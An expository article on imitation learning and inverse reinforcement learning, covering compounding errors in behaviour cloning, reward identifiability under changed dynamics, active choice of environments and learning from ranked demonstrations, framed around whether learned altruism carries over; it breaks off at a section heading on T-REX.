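# Whether agents that learn from demonstrations can act well beyond what they were shown, and whether learned altruism carries over

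## What does it mean to go beyond the demonstrations?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, handling objects or playing a video game, where showing the task is easier than defining what counts as doing it well. The recordings cover only some of the situations the program will later face, and its usefulness depends largely on how it acts in the others.

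In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) built a small example that shows the gap clearly. Three simulated chefs share a kitchen modelled on Overcooked, a video game about cooking and delivering dishes together, and two of them work each shift. One chef earns a reward for delivering, one for cooking, and one for both. All three are surly, meaning that each is somewhere between indifferent and mildly opposed to a colleague's success. A chef can help a colleague by passing an ingredient or get in the way by standing in front of the pot. A program receives a thousand recordings of their work and then takes one chef's place. It must be as helpful as its designers ask, although none of the recordings shows a helpful chef.

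### States, actions and rewards

A state fully describes the situation at one moment: where each cook stands, what each is holding, and what is in the pot. This kitchen has 3,420 states. In every state a cook has five possible actions, four for moving and one for interacting with whatever is in front of it. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the cooks' actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

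A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, for instance 1 when a chef delivers a dish and 0 otherwise. Agents in this literature maximise a long-run total of these numbers, usually with discounting, which means a reward arriving t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a dish delivered ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total, while a dish delivered now adds 1. Such an agent will cross the kitchen for no immediate reward if a full pot is close enough to make the walk worthwhile.

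### Copying the action, or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Its data are recorded pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator (the person or program on the recording) took there. The designer picks a family of policies, such as all those a certain neural network can express, and training selects the policy π that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimising the log loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded pairs. The resulting policy is ready to run, and training needs no reward function or knowledge of the dynamics.

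A cloned network returns action probabilities even in a state that no recording contains. These probabilities depend on how the network relates the new state to the recorded ones, and training doesn't test whether that relation makes sense for the task. If the policy is instead a table with one row per state, the row for an unseen state holds only the starting assumption, typically that all actions are equally likely.

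Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings but also needs the environment's dynamics, or at least a way to try actions out, and an assumption about how a demonstrator's rewards shape its actions. A typical algorithm proposes a reward function, works out the behaviour it would produce, compares that behaviour with the recordings, adjusts the reward function and repeats. This takes a lot of computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it requires repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement learning problem to solve the fairly easy problem of imitation. The output is a reward function, from which a planner then computes a policy.

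The extra work helps in unfamiliar situations. If the program starts in a corner where no recorded cook ever stood, the planner can use the dynamics to find a way back to the pot and the reward function to tell that the pot is worth reaching. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe the hope behind the method, which is that a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was learned under.

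IRL can in principle go beyond the demonstrations, but many reward functions explain the same behaviour and can recommend different actions in new situations. IRL therefore still has to extrapolate, though it extrapolates a reward instead of an action. Villin and Dimitrakakis, for example, start by assuming that states the data reveal little about carry no reward, because they consider this safer than imagining incentives there. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the designers rather than the demonstrations.

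### A model of imperfect demonstrators

To infer a demonstrator's reward function from behaviour, an algorithm needs a rule for how reward leads to behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call such a rule a model of behaviour. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Under that model, a single mistake by a tired cook would rule out the cook's true reward function.

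The usual repair is the softmax model, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s.

Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 1, the agent picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. (Lazzati and Metelli divide by β where this formula multiplies, so a large β in their notation means near-random behaviour.) Under this model, the more expected reward a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. The likelihood of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so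 a mistake makes the true reward function look less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The softmax model also introduces ambiguity, because only the product βQ affects behaviour. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the cooks' actions unchanged, so the recordings alone are not enough to distinguish strong preferences from careful execution. Villin and Dimitrakakis reduce this ambiguity by restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and assuming in advance that demonstrators are mostly consistent.

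A more serious risk is that the model omits one of the demonstrator's motives. Suppose a cook blocks the pot out of spite, but the model allows only for self-interest and carelessness. The inference can then fit the recordings by giving that cook a reward for standing in front of pots. An assistant that plans to serve the cook's inferred interests would make it easier for the cook to stand there.

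### Four ways of leaving the demonstrated range

The phrase "beyond the demonstrations" covers several distinct departures, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

- The states may be new: a dropped plate blocks the aisle, and no recorded cook ever had to walk around one.
- The dynamics or the task may change: the assistant moves to a kitchen with another layout, or a robot trained in simulation has to lift a real and heavier pan.
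- The performance asked for may exceed that of every demonstrator: according to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, one program played Overcooked better than the people it had watched, by piecing together the best parts of their play.
- The social attitude may be one that no demonstrator showed: the surly cooks' replacement has to help.

These departures need not occur together. A program that has correctly inferred a cook's rewards can plan with a larger β than the cook's and so make fewer mistakes. It then outperforms the cook in familiar states while being just as inconsiderate.

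A large dataset isn't necessarily broad in every respect either. Each recording in the kitchen experiment lasts a thousand steps, and together they contain about a million, or nearly 300 per state on average. The data may therefore cover the states well, though the cooks will have favoured some parts of the kitchen over others. But the data include only one kitchen layout and a narrow range of attitudes. The experiment measures concern for others on a scale from −5 to 5, and every cook falls between −0.25 and 0, one fortieth of the range.

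In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) went beyond the demonstrations in a different way, by changing the task while keeping the attitude within what people had shown. They recorded people from two cultural groups playing Overcooked, one group more altruistic on average than the other. According to I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, the program assigned to each group learned that group's degree of altruism and then applied it in a new scenario. This is evidence that a program can carry an attitude to a new task, but it leaves open whether a program can produce an attitude it never observed.

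### Why copied behaviour drifts

A cloned policy can reach unseen states even if the world hasn't changed, because its own mistakes take it there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classic analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, the task lasts H steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. One mistake can put the clone in a state the demonstrator never visited, where nothing in its training limits further errors. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. Multiplying the chance of a first mistake at each step by the number of steps left, then summing over all steps, gives an extra loss of order εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, their bound is 10, whereas 100 separate predictions at the same error rate would give an expected loss of only 0.1.

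A clone really does do this badly on some problems, so the quadratic growth is not just an artefact of a loose proof. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes it to the learner's inability to get back on track after an error. The best-known remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its shortfall against the demonstrator is then at most uHε, where H is the length of the task and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Where recovery is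 quick, u is small and the shortfall grows only linearly with H. DAgger works by collecting the demonstrator's answers for states missing from the original data, so it needs a demonstrator on call during training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better than this history suggests. Their argument considers whole recordings instead of single steps. A clone and a deterministic demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is in control. Training with the log loss on n recordings makes that chance fall in proportion to 1/n, with no additional factor of H, provided that the family of policies includes the demonstrator's own and uses the same parameters at every step. The clone's shortfall in total reward is then at most a constant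 times R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the family. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, the bound doesn't depend on H.

A mistake does as much harm as it did in 2010, but the estimate of how many recordings it takes to make one unlikely has changed. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, consulting the demonstrator during training brings no general improvement.

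The result depends heavily on its conditions, however. For demonstrators who act partly at random, as softmax cooks do, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H² when every step earns a reward. If the family of policies cannot represent the demonstrator, perhaps because the cook was reacting to a smell that the recorded state omits, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that part of the error will remain even with a better algorithm or more computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the amplification of such errors is avoidable in theory, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a point.

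Continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a robot's joint, make the problem worse, because a clone can exactly match a choice among five buttons but will always get an angle slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes execution errors that grow exponentially with H. This happens because two different systems can fit the same recordings, and a policy that imitates well enough to stabilise one will destabilise the other. Switching to IRL doesn't solve this if the learner neither knows the dynamics nor can try them out. Sufficiently varied demonstrations do solve it, even for simple cloning.

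This is a worst case. On a simulated walking robot, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in the shortfall as the task got longer. Robot builders also have working countermeasures. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two of them prevent exponential growth under suitable conditions: committing to several actions at a time before looking again, and adding noise while the demonstrator acts so that the recordings include recoveries. Researchers still dispute why the first one helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives the same reduction in accumulated error for a policy that merely acts on older observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found in its experiments that accumulating errors mattered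 most with only 100 demonstrations and could not alone explain the results.

All of this work concerns unseen states. A clone that copied the surly cooks without error would block the pot exactly as often as they did.

### What counts as success

Foster and colleagues measure the gap between the demonstrator's expected total reward and the learner's, without assuming that the demonstrator is any good. This comparison is suited to studying drift, but it doesn't show whether a learner has become helpful, because a learner that perfectly copies an unhelpful demonstrator has a gap of zero.

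Villin and Dimitrakakis compare their program with an oracle, an agent that plans with the cooks' true rewards and the same requested attitude. They record how well the remaining chef does with each, and how much the program's action probabilities differ from the oracle's. For changed dynamics, Villin and colleagues similarly measure the largest gap, across all available environments, between the best achievable result under the true reward and the result of planning with the learned reward. All of these measures require knowing the true rewards, which is easy when the experimenters wrote them but impossible with people.

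When the demonstrators are people, the nearest substitute is to have them do the new task too and compare their choices with the program's. A close match shows that the program predicts what these people would do. The comparison is less useful when designers want the program to play better or act more kindly than the demonstrators, because those improvements then count as errors.

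## When does a reward learned in one environment work in another?

Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, and some of them lead to terrible plans in an environment with different dynamics. How well a learned reward carries over therefore depends on which of them the program inferred.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Most of the theory uses a variant of the softmax model in which the demonstrator anticipates its own randomness and earns a small bonus at each step for keeping its choices varied. Researchers call this entropy regularisation. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward, bonuses included, that the demonstrator expects from state s onwards. Taking action a in state s is then worth Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state under the dynamics. The demonstrator picks a with probability exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). Taking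 logarithms and dividing by β gives

log π(a|s)/β = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

With unlimited recordings and a known β, an observer can work out the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains two unknowns, r and V, and the recordings show neither. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)/β − γE[V(s′)] + V(s).

The observer can put any numbers in place of V and obtain a reward function that would produce exactly the behaviour on the recordings. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). For one cook in a kitchen with 3,420 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 17,100 numbers. The cook's policy gives 13,680 constraints, four per state, because the five probabilities must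 add up to 1. That leaves 3,420 numbers free, one for each state.

Reward functions that fit the demonstrations differ by a term of the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Adding this term is called potential shaping. At each step, it adds the expected discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. Over a long run these additions and subtractions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This shifts the total reward for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999.

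The feasible set contains all the reward functions that explain the demonstrations equally well. For a softmax demonstrator with a known β, these are the rewards formed by adding any shaping term to the true reward. The set is larger if the observer assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action, because it then includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all actions are equally good. A softmax demonstrator's occasional mistakes help narrow the set, because their frequency shows how much worse the demonstrator considers the alternatives.

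Shaping is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. But the observer computes E[Φ(s′)] under the demonstrated dynamics and includes the result in a fixed reward for each state and action. If the action later leads to a different state, the reward stays the same.

### Two rooms and two buttons

A world with two rooms, A and B, is enough to show the damage. The demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for each step in room B and nothing in room A, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each room has a button labelled "move", which takes the agent to the other room, and one labelled "stay", which leaves it where it is. The best policy is to press "move" in A and "stay" in B.

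If we now shape the reward with a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B, pressing "move" in A earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and pressing "stay" in B earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. For an agent that starts in A, the best plan is still to go to B and stay there, which earns a total of 9, compared with 0 for staying in A and about 4.7 for going back and forth. The demonstrations therefore fit both reward functions equally well.

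Then an electrician swaps the wires in room A and leaves room B alone.

| Room and button | True reward | Shaped reward | Leads to, before | Leads to, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "move" | 0 | 9 | B | A |
| A, "stay" | 0 | 0 | A | B |
| B, "move" | 1 | −9 | A | A |
| B, "stay" | 1 | 0 | B | B |

Before the rewiring, lower rewards in B offset the 9 the agent got for pressing "move" in A. After the rewiring, the agent gets 9 every time it presses "move" in A and never reaches B, so pressing it forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. An agent already in B will leave, even though B is the only room with any true reward, because leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72 and staying is worth 0.

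A cloned policy would also get stuck in A, because it copies the demonstrated action "move" there, but in B it would stay where it is. Planning with a badly chosen reward from the feasible set can therefore be worse than copying the demonstrations.

An observer who knows that the demonstrator cares only about which room it is in can avoid this problem. The shaped reward treats the two buttons in A differently, as would any reward shaped with a potential that differs between the rooms in this example. If the reward may depend only on the state, the only thing left undetermined is a constant added everywhere, which affects no decision. But if the demonstrator also dislikes pressing "move", an observer who assumes it has no such dislike will attribute the effects of that dislike to the rooms.

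### Watching the same demonstrator under different dynamics

Without that assumption, the observer needs recordings from another environment. In the rewired rooms, the demonstrator presses "stay" in A to reach B. An agent maximizing the shaped reward would press "move" there, so these recordings rule out the shaped reward.

In general, a reward function has to lie in the feasible sets of both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with some potential Φ in one environment and some potential Ψ in the other produces the same reward function, and that function differs from the true reward by more than a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that if no such pair of potentials exists, watching a demonstrator with the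 same reward in both environments determines the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run. For every state and action, an equation sets the two shaping terms equal. The unknowns are the values of Φ and Ψ at each state, so there are 2|S| of them, where |S| is the number of states. Setting both potentials to the same constant always solves the system, so at most 2|S| − 1 of the equations can be independent. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the number of independent equations, which is the rank of the coefficient matrix, reaches 2|S| − 1.

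The two-room example passes the test. The equation for "stay" in B gives Φ(B) = Ψ(B), and the one for "move" in B then gives Φ(A) = Ψ(A). With these, the equation for "move" in A gives Φ(A) = Φ(B). All the potentials therefore equal the same constant, and the rank is 3, as required for two states.

Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them reached the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 cells, where the two environments differed only in how often a move did not go as intended. The environments can even have the same dynamics if the demonstrators discount the future at different rates and the actions' effects vary enough.

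Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer has. Suppose a cook is happier on sunny days. The cook cannot influence the weather, so this preference never affects their choices, and recordings of them cooking won't reveal it in any kitchen. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward cannot be fully identified if even one state variable, like the weather, depends only on its own past values.

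The same example shows why an agent may not need to identify the reward fully. A planner that is wrong about the cook's taste for sunshine still acts correctly in any kitchen where it cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second rank condition for the weaker goal of acting optimally in one particular new environment. This condition holds exactly when watching the demonstrator in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid where random winds pushed the agent around, observing four demonstrators facing different wind patterns was enough to plan correctly under an unseen pattern, even though it did not fully determine the reward.

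They found the same with a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet a reward learned at two low levels of volatility predicted the firm's best investments at a much higher one. When they allowed the reward to depend only on sales, existing capital and investment, the same two environments determined it exactly, not just up to a constant.

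Each cook's partner helps determine what happens next, so changing the partner can change the dynamics that the cook faces, just as changing the kitchen's layout can.

### Nearly identical environments

All these conditions assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, which would take infinitely many recordings to learn. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test becomes misleading when the number of recordings is finite.

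Their counterexample also has two states, 0 and 1, and the demonstrator earns 1 for each step in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. Suppose the observer infers the opposite of the true reward, a penalty of 1 for each step in state 1. This fits the demonstrations perfectly in the first environment, where the demonstrator acts at random under either reward. It fits almost perfectly in the second, because the demonstrator's only meaningful choice matters so little that its preference barely shows. The two environments still pass the rank test, however small the effect of that one action. A planner using the inferred reward will tend to leave state 1 in a new environment where it could choose to stay.

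The geometry explains what went wrong. In a world with two states, and ignoring constants, each feasible set is a straight line through the true reward. With perfect knowledge, two lines that aren't parallel meet only at the true reward. With finite data, each line widens into a band. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the bands overlap only near the true reward, but if they are nearly parallel, the overlap stretches a long way and may include the true reward's opposite.

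Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. They compare the directions in which shaping can move the reward in each environment. The smallest principal angle is always zero, since constants belong to both sets of directions. The next one, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank test succeeds, so it replaces a yes or no with a degree. If the demonstrators fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward in both environments, then a planner using that reward loses at most

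ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

under any dynamics whatsoever, where η and σ depend on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound.

The guarantee is weak in practice because σ can be very small. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and β = 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The bound also gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, so it is harder to learn a transferable reward from an expert who rarely errs. These are worst-case figures, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far better proofs could reduce them.

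An experiment in a windy grid also tested the predicted trend. One demonstrator acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. The learner then had to plan for a south wind and for calm weather with the actions relabelled. The number of recordings per demonstrator ranged from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds made the demonstrators' two environments more different, which increased θ₂, and the learned reward then transferred better to both tests.

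A reward learned in a single environment can work in a new one that closely resembles it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the loss remains small when the reward fits well and the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. When a reward is learned from two environments, however, it helps if those two differ a lot from each other.

### Choosing from the feasible set

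Often the observer has recordings from only one environment and can't expect to get more. The observer must then choose which reward in the feasible set to plan with. Lazzati and Metelli classify existing methods by how they make this choice.

Many popular algorithms return whichever reward function they find that fits the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods "best-case" because they work if that reward happens to resemble the true one, and point to several experiments in which such methods failed to generalise. A worst-case method looks for the policy whose largest possible loss, over all fitting rewards within some bounds, is smallest. This is too cautious and generally hard to compute. An average-case method weights the fitting rewards and minimises the expected loss. This is simple because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward, so planning for all the weighted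 rewards is the same as planning with their mean, or centroid.

We still have to choose how much weight to give each reward function. Lazzati and Metelli proved that giving equal weight to every reward function with entries between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any data. They instead give equal weight to all reward functions that keep two quantities within fixed limits: the value of each state, and the amount by which each action falls short of the best. Every policy the demonstrator might have shown then gets the same share of the weight in the demonstrated environment, though this may not hold in the new one.

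For the entropy-regularised demonstrator, the centroid follows almost directly from the formula for r(s,a) above. The possible values of the unknown V are symmetric around zero, so averaging cancels V and leaves log π(a|s)/β, the scaled logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the centroid is 1 for each demonstrated action in a visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

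Estimating such a reward takes few recordings. If a demonstrator always takes the best action and visits 100 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 per recording, the bound implies that 76 recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. This assumes that each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states. Planning with the centroid in the original environment also gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

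The centroid can fail in a new environment, such as the rewired rooms. It gives a reward of 1 for "move" in A and 1 for "stay" in B. An agent in B stays there, which is a better result than the shaped reward gives. But an agent in A gets 1 per step for pressing "move", which leaves it in A, where there is no true reward.

Lazzati and Metelli saw this kind of behaviour in their own simulation. A demonstrator on a ten-by-ten grid walked a few steps to the right and stopped, and the new environment reversed all four arrow actions. The planner tried to replay the demonstrated actions wherever the demonstrator had been. It behaved much like a policy designed to reproduce the demonstrator's visits to each state-action pair. Averaging is reasonable when there is no further information, but much of what it carries into the new environment is the demonstrator's habits.

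### Choosing which dynamics to watch

If the learner can record more demonstrations, it should do so in environments that resolve the ambiguity about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the required precision, and in a simple maze it clearly outperformed methods confined to one environment.

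Villin and colleagues work under more realistic limits. In each of n rounds, their learner picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list, such as the weights and surfaces available in a robot laboratory, and receives m recordings. In this scenario, changing the set-up is easy, but making the recordings takes a skilled operator's time, which is expensive.

To choose between the available dynamics, the learner estimates how much the demonstrator's behaviour under each would change if the reward changed slightly. The more the behaviour would change, the more informative recordings made under those dynamics are about that change in the reward. If the behaviour would not change, as with potential shaping, no number of recordings will help. The learner first cycles through all the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the dynamics whose recordings should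 be most informative about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

The guarantee applies to the largest loss across the available dynamics. Up to logarithmic factors, this loss is at most a constant times

d⋆d_U/(nm),

where d_U is the number of independent directions in which the available dynamics can reveal the reward, and d⋆ is a similar count that also reflects noise. Doubling the number of recordings therefore roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. The corresponding bound for cycling through the list throughout has the number of dynamics in place of d_U, so the theory promises an advantage when the list is longer than d_U.

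For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an additional term that measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that can't be learned from the dynamics on the list. More recordings cannot reduce this term. In the two-room world, an observer who sees only the original wiring cannot learn how much of the 9 for pressing "move" is an advance.

One set of experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. In each of 20 repetitions, Villin and colleagues constructed ten training dynamics, gave each method 100 recordings of 100 steps, and tested the result on 1,000 unseen dynamics. They varied how the training dynamics differed from each other. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally, including plain imitation. The table gives the largest loss over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100,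 for two kinds of varied training list. In an "even" list, all pairs of dynamics differed to a similar degree, and in an "uneven" list, some dynamics were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
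| RIME, imitation made robust to varying dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, imitation by fooling a classifier, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the even list, most of the benefit comes from seeing several environments, and choosing among them adds little. On the uneven list, actively choosing environments cuts the loss by about a third compared with cycling through them.

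Behaviour cloning also did better than IRL when both learned from only one environment. Inferring a reward had an advantage over copying here only when the demonstrations came from varied dynamics. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for IRL, though it agrees with the two-room example.

A second experiment used 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 recordings to match what cycling achieved with 100. The paper's claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the 1/n guarantee doesn't apply to this version because the proof requires the warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 recordings. In the random environments too, a longer warm-up always gave worse results, so for now the warm-up seems to reduce performance.

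The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes, which made up about a third of the list. When walls block every goal but leave the agent room to move, a softmax demonstrator wanders aimlessly. The learner can infer from this that the ordinary cells are all worth the same, which it couldn't infer from watching a demonstrator head straight for a goal.

The theory doesn't fully account for these gains. In the random environments, the reward had 100 components but the list had only ten entries, far fewer than the number of directions to learn, so the comparison of bounds gives no reason to expect active choice to do better. All the environments were small enough for exact calculation. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they leave larger problems to future work.

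### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, including the value of β. People come with no such specification.

An error in β does fairly little harm. An observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large. A planner that always takes the best action still chooses the same actions, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Villin and colleagues show that for a planner that follows the softmax rule, the added loss grows at most with the square of the relative error, so the bound for a 10% error is a hundredth of the bound for a 100% error. The scale matters, however, if someone later combines the inferred reward with another one, such as a penalty for breaking things.

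A similar result can be proved for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, and more demonstrations do not remove the remaining loss. The proof requires that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the behaviour in every available environment. A cook who slightly overvalues soup meets this condition. The result does not cover a model that leaves out a large motive, such as spite.

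A wrong discount factor can do more harm and be harder to notice. Suppose the demonstrator can pay a toll once to leave room A for good and live in room B, which is worth 1 per step. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the future in B is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 to it, and it pays any toll below 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would expect it to pay up to 9v for a room worth v per step, and so concludes that B is worth only 1/9 per step.

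Watching the demonstrator face a range of tolls only makes the observer more certain of this figure. The inferred reward even correctly predicts which other tolls the demonstrator will pay, but it fails when the time pattern changes. If a toll of 0.3 now buys a single step in B, the demonstrator values that step at 0.5 and pays, but a planner with the inferred reward and a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 0.1 and refuses.

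Recordings of such short visits would reveal the mistake. The demonstrator gives up as much as 0.5 for one, so the observer would infer that B is worth about 0.56 per step. B's reward can't be both 0.56 and 1/9, so the observer would have reason to question the discount factor, but only if the recordings included stays of different lengths.

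## Can a learner outperform the people it learned from?

The observer in the toll example went wrong by assuming the demonstrator was more patient than it was. Assuming too much skill leads to a similar mistake, and is the main reason ordinary IRL tends to produce learners that perform about as well as their demonstrators.

Suppose a novice cook always carries onions to the pot the long way round the counter because he has never noticed the shorter route. IRL looks for a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal. Under the softmax model, an occasional detour can be explained by chance, but a detour on every trip is too regular, so the reward function fits better if it rewards the long route itself. A planner that maximises this reward will also take the long route, and more reliably than the novice did.

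Planning with a larger β removes random slips but not systematic faults, because the learner has mistaken those faults for preferences. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed as a remedy giving the learner several attempts of different quality and telling it which are better.

### Learning from ranked attempts

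When the attempts are ranked, the learner no longer has to assume that any of them is good. It needs a reward function whose totals put the attempts in the right order. A reward of zero everywhere fails because it gives every attempt the same total.

A ranking can also supply information that a perfect demonstration lacks. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions, which lead to a good state, a poor state and a far worse one. An expert always goes to the good state, so watching the expert reveals nothing about the other two. If the good state later becomes unreachable, the learner has no reason to avoid the worst state unless it has also seen the two bad states ranked.

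In an idealised calculation, each randomly drawn comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of the original set. Brown and colleagues note that nobody can draw comparisons this way in practice. Real attempts at a task resemble one another, and many comparisons between them repeat information.

A ranking also doesn't determine how the reward changes beyond the best attempt. If three walking robots cover one, two and three metres, their order can be explained by a reward that keeps growing with distance or by one that grows up to three metres and then falls. The learner can outperform the third robot only if the function it fits happens to keep rising past three metres and the true reward does too.

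The algorithm that Brown, Goo and colleagues built on this idea is T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. A neural network assigns a number to each state, and R̂(τ) is the sum of these numbers over a recording τ. The probability that recording τ₂ is better than τ₁ is then

P(τ₂ better than τ₁) = exp(R̂(τ₂)) / (exp(R̂(τ₁)) + exp(R̂(τ₂))).

This is the softmax rule again, with two recordings in place of the actions. If the totals differ by 3, the network gives the recording with the higher total a 95% chance of being the better one. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the pairs, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct order. A pair adds about 0.05 to this loss if the network orders it correctly by a margin of 3, and about 3.05 if the network orders it wrongly by the same margin.

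Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, which is little data for a neural network. T-REX therefore compares thousands of short clips and labels each clip with the rank of the recording it comes from. Some labels will be wrong, since a good game can contain a bad moment. In most of the video games, the clip from the better recording also starts no earlier than the other clip, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. The experimenters covered the score and the number of lives so the network could not read them off the screen.

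A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward. T-REX needs only the states the demonstrators passed through, not their actions.

### How far T-REX got

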